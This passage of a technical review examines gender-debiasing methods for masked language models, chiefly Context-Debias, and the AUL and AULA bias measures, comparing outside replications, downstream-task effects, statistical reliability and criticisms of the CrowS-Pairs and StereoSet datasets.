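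Yang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *ADEPT*, got much worse results when they ran the method on the large version of BERT with the original settings. All three SEAT effects grew in size: SEAT-6 went from 0.37 to 0.94, SEAT-7 from 0.42 to −0.81 and SEAT-8 from −0.26 to −0.94. The CrowS-Pairs score, which is ideally 50, went from 55.7 to 47.7, so the model was closer to neutral but now rated the less stereotypical sentence as more likely slightly more often. Their own method, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters, scored 0.12, −0.57 and 0.13 on SEAT and 48.9 on CrowS-Pairs.

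The fresh run also damaged the model's general language ability. Its score on StereoSet's check for nonsensical answers fell only from 86.3 to 84.4 on the gender items, but from 84.2 to 58.0 across all four types of bias. One possible reason is that the drift loss only covers sentences with gendered words, so nothing directly protects the model's behaviour in other sentences. Yang and colleagues also plotted the word vectors and found that Context-Debias had split neutral and gendered words into two distant groups, as would be expected from a loss that penalises every overlap between them.

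Yang and colleagues' result is evidence that the method transfers poorly, but not that it fails on the models Kaneko and Bollegala designed it for. Kaneko and Bollegala tuned the settings on smaller models, and Yang and colleagues did not retune them for a model with twice as many layers.

He, Xia and colleagues (2022) report the most favorable outside test in *MABEL*. They tested the model that Kaneko and Bollegala released, based on the smaller BERT, and averaged three runs. MABEL's own method trains BERT on pairs of sentences in which one implies the other, together with copies in which the genders are swapped. Besides the familiar tests, they used Bias-in-Bios, where a system predicts people's occupations from their biographies and is scored on the gap between men and women in the percentage of correct predictions.

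| Test | BERT | Context-Debias | MABEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender (50 is ideal) | 60.3 | 59.4 | 56.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (50 is ideal) | 57.3 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Bias-in-Bios gap (lower is better) | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Inference test, average probability of "neutral" | 79.9% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| WinoBias Type 1 gap (lower is better) | 32.8 | 26.1 | 23.7 |
| WinoBias Type 2 gap (lower is better) | 12.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
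| GLUE average (higher is better) | 81.8 | 79.4 | 82.0 |

Context-Debias did worse than MABEL on every bias test, but it reduced bias in all three tasks, although the change on Bias-in-Bios is small enough to be noise. The improvement on WinoBias is the most convincing, because the Type 1 gap narrowed by 6.7 points and the standard deviation between runs was about one point. On the inference test, the probability of "neutral" rose by 5.9 points, close to the 5.5-point rise in the original paper, although He and colleagues trained their inference systems on a different dataset.

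The outside results for CrowS-Pairs seem to conflict. The score fell by eight points in Yang and colleagues' test but rose by 0.8 points in He and colleagues'. The rise means little, since the gender part of CrowS-Pairs has fewer than 300 pairs and 0.8 points amounts to about two of them. The fall is too large to dismiss in this way, but it comes from a different model and a new debiasing run.

### Does lower bias in the model carry over to tasks?

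Kaneko and Bollegala examined this question themselves and got less encouraging results. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) debiased seven masked language models in three ways: with Context-Debias, with further training on text with the genders swapped, and with further training using more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They compared all 28 models, the seven originals and 21 debiased versions, on three intrinsic measures (StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and the attention-weighted version of AUL) and three tasks. The tasks were Bias-in-Bios, an inference test and a similarity test that checks whether "a nurse is walking" seems closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking".

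Debiasing generally lowered the intrinsic bias scores. Bias on the similarity test mostly fell too, but it often rose on the other two tasks. Applying Context-Debias to the smaller BERT improved all three intrinsic scores but worsened all three task scores.

Intrinsic scores also predicted bias in the tasks poorly. Kaneko and colleagues ranked the 28 models on each measure and computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Only two of the nine correlations were statistically significant, at 0.53 and 0.30. For Bias-in-Bios, all three correlations were slightly negative. When they measured the intrinsic scores again after the models had learned the tasks, only one correlation was significant.

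They attribute this to models relearning bias from the task data. Male words outnumber female words by 2.5 to 1 in the inference data, 1.7 to 1 in the biographies and 1.6 to 1 in the similarity data, and more models became more biased on tasks with greater imbalance. But the more imbalanced datasets were also larger, ranging from 5,700 training examples for similarity to 393,000 for inference, so three tasks cannot separate the effect of imbalance from that of longer training.

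Kaneko and colleagues also measured bias in two of the models every 500 training steps, and it increased in both the original and debiased versions. This supports relearning as an explanation, but not as the whole explanation. Relearning alone should only bring the debiased models back to the original level of bias, yet some were more biased than the originals even early in training.

He and colleagues found the opposite with the same version of BERT, which showed almost no improvement on intrinsic measures but less bias in the tasks. The disagreement comes partly from the measures. On the inference test, He and colleagues measured how neutral the answers were overall, while Kaneko and colleagues measured the difference between sentences about men and women, which can grow even as a model becomes more neutral overall. On Bias-in-Bios, however, both groups measured the gap between men and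 women, and they still disagree about the direction of the change.

He and colleagues provide stronger evidence that Context-Debias can help in a task, because they reported the variation between runs and had no reason to favor a competing method. But their evidence comes from a single debiased model. Neither study supports using intrinsic scores to predict results in a task, and Kaneko and colleagues explicitly advise against relying on those scores alone.

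One response is to debias a model while it learns the task. Mao, Yu and colleagues, in *Debiasing Intrinsic Bias and Application Bias Jointly via Invariant Risk Minimization*, attribute the gap between intrinsic bias and application bias to treating debiasing and fine-tuning as separate steps. *Causal-Debias* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2023), by members of the same group, combines the two steps. Figures that He and colleagues collected for Bias-in-Bios suggest that debiasing during task training can reduce bias but also lower accuracy. INLP, applied to the task itself, reduced the typical gap per occupation to 0.067, compared with 0.137 for Context-Debias, but its accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 83.7% for Context-Debias.

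### Damage to task performance

In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) next asked whether standard tests hide some of the harm that debiasing does. Debiasing should most affect sentences that mention women or occupations, but GLUE contains few of them. The researchers therefore scored these sentences separately on nine GLUE tasks, using a case-sensitive version of BERT.

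In all nine tasks, Context-Debias reduced performance more on sentences with female words than on the full test set. The average loss was 0.63 points on those sentences and 0.30 points overall. On three tasks, the debiased model beat the original overall but did worse on sentences with female words. Swapping genders in the training data caused a larger average loss on these sentences, 1.64 points.

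The pattern is credible because it is consistent across tasks, but the individual differences are tiny. RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, has 113 items with female words, so the reported loss of 0.65 points amounts to less than one answer. The figures for WNLI, a small pronoun test, are even less informative because only six of its items mention an occupation.

Tests by other groups suggest that Context-Debias hurts performance more than the original paper reported. Accuracy on RTE fell by 8.0 points in He and colleagues' test of the released model and by 8.3 points in Yang and colleagues' rerun, compared with 0.6 points in the original paper and 0.4 points in Kaneko and colleagues' 2023 study. On MRPC, where a system decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, Yang and colleagues' score fell from 83.1 to 70.3, compared with a 1.1-point drop in the original paper.

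The 2023 study may have found less damage partly because it applied the debiasing during fine-tuning for each task rather than before it. But this can't explain the original paper's result, because Kaneko and Bollegala debiased BERT before fine-tuning, as was done with He and colleagues' released model. Two outside groups found losses of about eight points on the same task, so Context-Debias will probably do more damage than its developers reported.

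### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

The last follow-up, *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin, 2024), compared debiasing by fine-tuning with debiasing by in-context learning, which puts instructions or examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. It used eight small language models with 61 million to 256 million parameters. The fine-tuning used either Context-Debias or gender-swapped text. For in-context learning, one prompt asked for an unbiased answer and the other contained examples designed to counter gender stereotypes.

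To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched the methods on how much bias each removed. With bias removal matched, both fine-tuning methods reduced performance on reading comprehension, inference and coreference more than the prompts did. Context-Debias also changed the models' internal vectors the most. The average cosine similarity between the vectors before and after debiasing was 0.51 to 0.60 for Context-Debias, depending on the task, and 0.81 to 0.87 for the simple instruction.

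Intrinsic scores also correlated more strongly with bias in the tasks when the models learned the tasks from prompts (0.29 to 0.44) than when they were fine-tuned (−0.02 to 0.25). The tasks included BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when the text doesn't give the answer. The difference appeared in all nine comparisons, but with only eight models a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and none did. Kaneko and colleagues concluded that findings about fine-tuned models may not apply to prompted ones, but warned that skipping tests on real tasks would still be a substantial risk.

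Another practical advantage of prompting is that it doesn't require access to a model's parameters. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) proposes a debiasing method for large language models and compares it with four baselines, three of which use prompts. The fourth is Auto-Debias, whose own paper had used Context-Debias as a baseline four years earlier.

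## All Unmasked Likelihood as a bias measure, and how surveys treat the four works

### How AUL scores a sentence

A masked language model cannot directly compute the probability of a whole sentence. To compare the paired sentences in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, researchers therefore have to build a score from its predictions of single tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual starting point is the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), which hides each token in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens:

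PLL(S) = Σ log P(w | S without w) over all tokens w in the sentence S.

The StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores divide the sentence into M, the words that differ between the two versions, and U, the words they share. Kaneko and Bollegala give the example of "John completed his PhD in machine learning" and "Mary completed her PhD in machine learning". In the first sentence, M contains "John" and "his", and U contains the other five words. The StereoSet score predicts the words in M:

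SSS(S) = (1/|M|) Σ log P(w | U) over the words w in M,

where |M| is the number of words in M. This may favor "John" over "Mary" simply because "John" is more common in the training text. The CrowS-Pairs score avoids the problem by predicting the shared words instead:

CPS(S) = Σ log P(w | M and the rest of U) over the words w in U.

AUL shows the model the complete sentence and asks it to predict every token:

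AUL(S) = (1/|S|) Σ log P(w | S) over all tokens w in S.

AULA multiplies each term by α, the average attention the model gives to that token, so that articles and prepositions count for less:

AULA(S) = (1/|S|) Σ α log P(w | S) over all tokens w in S.

For the sentence about John, the scores work as follows.

| Score | Words hidden | Words predicted |
|---|---|---|
| PLL | Each of the seven words, one at a time | All seven |
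| StereoSet score | "John" and "his" together | "John", "his" |
| CrowS-Pairs score | Each of the five shared words, one at a time | "completed", "PhD", "in", "machine", "learning" |
| AUL and AULA | None | All seven |

Whichever score is used to compare the sentences, the bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher than the anti-stereotypical one. The neutral value is 50 because a model with no overall preference would score the stereotypical sentence higher in half the pairs. Small deviations from 50 mean little, since chance alone can produce them. On the 1,508 pairs in CrowS-Pairs, an unbiased model's score would fall within 2.5 points of 50 in 95% of cases.

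### Kaneko and Bollegala's evidence for AUL

Kaneko and Bollegala compared the scores on a case-sensitive version of BERT and the large versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of the model's top guesses that were correct. "Old score" means the CrowS-Pairs score for the CrowS-Pairs dataset and the StereoSet score for the StereoSet dataset.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, old score | Accuracy, AUL | Bias, old score | Bias, AUL | Bias, AULA |
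|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, BERT | 62.98 | 82.76 | 58.62 | 52.92 | 54.05 |
| CrowS-Pairs, RoBERTa | 68.11 | 99.54 | 65.45 | 62.40 | 59.48 |
| CrowS-Pairs, ALBERT | 56.20 | 88.01 | 60.41 | 53.25 | 53.05 |
| StereoSet, BERT | 2.20 | 92.16 | 57.26 | 50.28 | 51.38 |
| StereoSet, RoBERTa | 3.17 | 98.88 | 61.97 | 59.07 | 55.98 |
| StereoSet, ALBERT | 2.21 | 81.19 | 58.88 | 58.07 | 58.31 |

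Kaneko and Bollegala argue that a bias score is unreliable if the model can't predict the words it depends on. But AUL has an advantage in accuracy because the model's input includes the words it has to predict. Accuracy also matters less than they suggest. "The chess player was ___" has many sensible completions, so the model's top guess will rarely be one of StereoSet's two candidates, but it can still give one candidate a clearly higher probability than the other.

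AUL and AULA give lower bias scores than the older measures in every row, and Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the older measures overestimate bias. The lower scores alone can't establish this, because nobody knows how biased the models really are.

They blame the overestimate partly on word frequency. In three billion tokens of Wikipedia and books, the words for advantaged groups tended to be more common than those for disadvantaged groups. When they hid every token in the sentence, RoBERTa's bias score was 65.14 for pairs that target advantaged groups and 37.05 for pairs that target disadvantaged groups. AUL reduced this gap from 28.1 points to 12.9, and AULA reduced it to 9.0. But the CrowS-Pairs score leaves out predictions of the words that differ between the sentences, so a test that hides every token doesn't show that the score has the same problem.

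Human ratings are more relevant evidence. For each pair in CrowS-Pairs, six people, including the one who wrote it, had judged whether it expressed a bias. Kaneko and Bollegala tested how well each score separated the pairs that more than three people considered biased from the others. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With BERT, the area was 0.71 for AULA, 0.68 for AUL, 0.57 for the CrowS-Pairs score and 0.45 for the StereoSet score.

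The advantage is much smaller with ALBERT, where AULA achieved 0.57, AUL 0.56 and the StereoSet score 0.53. The test also has a conceptual weakness, because the raters judged whether a pair expresses a stereotype, not whether a model has learned it. Even a perfect measure would show no agreement with the raters if the model were unbiased.

### Can a model simply copy the words?

A model that sees "John" might predict "John" without using the rest of the sentence. Kaneko and Bollegala respond that the model compresses its input before predicting, so it can't always recover every word. To test whether context matters, they shuffled the tokens in each sentence. On CrowS-Pairs, accuracy fell from 99.54% to 80.82% for RoBERTa, from 82.76% to 69.63% for BERT, and from 88.01% to 80.86% for ALBERT.

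The drop shows that the models use context, but RoBERTa still recovered four out of five tokens from scrambled sentences, so copying could explain most of its accuracy. It also recovered 93.88% of tokens in StereoSet's nonsensical sentences.

The experiment measured accuracy, not bias, so it doesn't rule out that AUL scores one sentence higher because its words are easier to copy. *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (Liu, 2024) shows how small the differences in scores can be. On CrowS-Pairs, RoBERTa's AUL averaged about −0.02 for the sentence the model preferred and −0.07 for the other. These scores correspond to high probabilities for the words in both sentences, typically about 98% and 93% per token.

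Unusual names may cause a further problem. In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed that PLL inflates the scores of words outside a model's vocabulary, which the model has to split into pieces. They solve this by hiding the later pieces of the word along with the one being predicted. Because AUL shows the model every piece, it may have a similar problem and can't use this solution. This could affect pairs that differ only in a name, such as one in CrowS-Pairs that contrasts "Eugene" with "LaShawnda".

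### The developers' comparison of five measures

Kaneko and Bollegala continued to use the measure in their own research, including the 2022 study of whether debiasing carries over to tasks. They then worked with Naoaki Okazaki to compare it with four alternatives in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples* (2023). They fine-tuned 11 versions each of BERT and ALBERT on sentences with gendered words, raising the share of male sentences from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They argued that a good measure of gender bias should rise with that share. The table gives the correlations for models fine-tuned on news and on books.

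| Measure | BERT, news | BERT, books | ALBERT, news | ALBERT, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template-based score | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| StereoSet score | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs score | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| AUL | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| AULA | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

AULA came first and AUL second in all four experiments, which is consistent with the human ratings. But the correlations are modest. With only 11 models, a correlation must reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, and only AULA's best result comes close.

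A model that gives male words a higher probability than female ones also isn't necessarily more stereotyped. In CrowS-Pairs, "Women are always too sensitive about things" is the stereotypical sentence, so a model that simply gives "men" a higher probability would look less biased on that pair. This may explain why none of the measures did very well.

The comparison covers only English. Kaneko and colleagues had studied gender bias in masked language models for several languages in 2022, and they planned to extend the comparison to other languages.

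### Independent tests and objections

Liu, at Tianjin University, objects that counting preferences ignores their strength. Suppose a model slightly prefers the anti-stereotypical sentence in half the pairs and strongly prefers the stereotypical sentence in the other half. Its bias score is 50, although its preferences clearly lean toward the stereotypical sentences overall. The objection applies equally to the StereoSet score, the CrowS-Pairs score and AUL.

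Liu also recalculated the scores on random samples containing 30% to 80% of CrowS-Pairs. The AUL results matched those on the full dataset only at 80%. At most other sampling rates, BERT scored as more biased than ALBERT instead of less. However, BERT and ALBERT score 52.92 and 53.25 on the full dataset, a difference of about five pairs. Because the models are nearly tied, the change of order doesn't show that AUL is unreliable when models differ substantially.

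Liu's alternative keeps AUL as the score for each sentence, because of its high prediction accuracy, but replaces the count. It fits one bell curve (a normal distribution) to the scores of the stereotypical sentences and another to those of the anti-stereotypical sentences. The first new measure, KLS, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), which indicates how poorly distribution Q approximates distribution P:

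KLS = 100 × max(KL(P‖Q), KL(Q‖P)) / (KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)),

where P and Q are the two curves. KLS gave the same ranking of models at every sampling rate, but it has a more serious flaw than the count. If the curves have the same width, the two divergences are equal and KLS is exactly 50, however far apart the curves are. A model that preferred every stereotypical sentence by the same margin would therefore count as unbiased, whereas its AUL bias score would be 100. Liu's second measure, JSS, does respond to the distance between the curves.

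Zalkikar and Chandra (2025) pose a stronger challenge in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*. They hide one token at a time and compare the model's top guess with the actual token. Their main measure, ΔPA, is the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, weighted by attention. They tested four models, including a version of BERT that ignores capital letters. The table gives this version's bias scores on CrowS-Pairs.

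| Type of bias | Pairs | CrowS-Pairs score | AUL | AULA | ΔPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,508 | 60.48 | 48.34 | 48.21 | 60.81 |
| Religion | 105 | 71.43 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 60.95 |
| Race | 516 | 58.14 | 48.84 | 49.42 | 62.02 |
| Socioeconomic status | 172 | 59.88 | 43.02 | 40.70 | 62.21 |
| Disability | 60 | 61.67 | 38.33 | 41.67 | 75.00 |
| Physical appearance | 63 | 63.49 | 30.16 | 33.33 | 73.02 |

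For physical appearance, AUL indicates a strong preference for the anti-stereotypical sentences, while the measures that hide words indicate the opposite. Even with only 63 pairs, this is unlikely to be due to chance. The measures disagree much less for RoBERTa, where the overall scores are 58.75 with AUL, 59.35 with the CrowS-Pairs score and 60.15 with ΔPA.

It is unclear which measures are right about BERT. The CrowS-Pairs score and ΔPA agree, but this is limited support for either, because both hide words and could have the same errors. The choice depends partly on what the measure is for. Zalkikar and Chandra prefer to hide words because masked models learn by predicting hidden words. Kaneko and Bollegala prefer complete sentences because most applications, such as sentiment classifiers, use them.

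Zalkikar and Chandra also retrained each model on only the stereotypical or only the anti-stereotypical sentences in CrowS-Pairs, then checked whether each measure detected a change in the right direction for each type of bias. AUL was right 93% of the time, AULA 88% and the CrowS-Pairs score 94%, compared with 99% to 100% for their own four measures. The retraining hid words, which favors measures that also hide words, but AUL still did no better than the CrowS-Pairs score it was supposed to improve on.

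They report that at least one of their measures also agreed better with human ratings than AUL and AULA did, for both BERT and RoBERTa. This is weaker evidence, because only 58 pairs counted as unbiased, against 1,450 biased ones, and having four measures gave them four chances to do better than AUL and AULA.

### Flawed sentence pairs

AUL changes how a model scores the sentences in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but it can't correct the sentences. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined random samples of 100 tests from each dataset. They found that only 6% of StereoSet's single-sentence tests, the kind used with AUL, and 3% of CrowS-Pairs tests had no problems. Disregarding basic faults such as spelling mistakes and mismatched grammar raised the figures only to 10% and 7%.

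One pair in CrowS-Pairs is about whether a "Scottish" or an "American" horse would win a race, which has nothing to do with a harmful stereotype. Another contrasts "Vince was poor so he had very little money" with the same sentence about a rich Vince. Any competent model should rate the first version as more likely because the second makes no sense. With enough pairs like this, a fair model would score above 50. Blodgett and colleagues therefore criticize both datasets for treating 50 as unbiased without justifying that score or choosing pairs for which it would be correct.

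Kaneko and Bollegala replied that AUL isn't tied to any dataset and that they used these two datasets because they were the most common benchmarks. They also suggested that flawed pairs can be identified by low agreement among the raters. For example, only two raters saw a racial stereotype in the pair about Eugene and LaShawnda, who "loved participating in historical reenactments".

The first part of the reply is correct, but the second is insufficient. Zalkikar and Chandra's criteria require at least three of the six raters to see a bias and most of those raters to agree on its type, and 96% of the pairs in CrowS-Pairs meet them. Blodgett and colleagues found faults in 97% of the pairs they sampled, so most of the faulty pairs must also meet the criteria.

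### Treatment in surveys

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) divides bias measures into three groups, by whether they use a model's embeddings, its probabilities or the text it generates. It places AUL and AULA in the second group, with the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores. The survey gives their formulas and accepts, without testing it, Kaneko and Bollegala's argument that giving the model the whole sentence can improve accuracy and avoids bias in the choice of words to mask.

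The survey is more critical of the group as a whole. It repeats Blodgett and colleagues' doubts about the 50% standard and adds that choosing between two sentences may not reflect how often a model would produce a stereotype. Based partly on Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki's own 2022 study, it also warns that such measures may be only weakly related to bias in real tasks. It recommends using them alongside tests on a specific task.

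*Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) goes further by running AUL and AULA itself. On CrowS-Pairs, AUL gave its highest scores for disability (73.33) and physical appearance (57.14). The survey also reports that AUL showed bias on StereoSet "most clearly" for race (51.56) and profession (49.26), but both scores are too close to 50 to show bias. Its highest AULA score on CrowS-Pairs, 82.76 for socioeconomic status, may be mislabelled, because 72 of the 87 age pairs gives this percentage and no whole number of the 172 socioeconomic pairs does.

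*Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* repeats the original reasons for preferring AUL to the CrowS-Pairs score, so its experiments illustrate the measure more than they test it.

The debiasing methods fit less easily into surveys of large language models. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* sorts such methods by whether they act before training, during training, while the model is running, or after it has produced its output. Context-Debias fits the during-training category, which includes methods that add terms to the loss function. GP-GloVe and dictionary-based debiasing are harder to place because they work on static embeddings, which, as the survey points out, large language models don't use. The survey includes WEAT, the main test for such embeddings, only because later tests of sentence embeddings are based on it.
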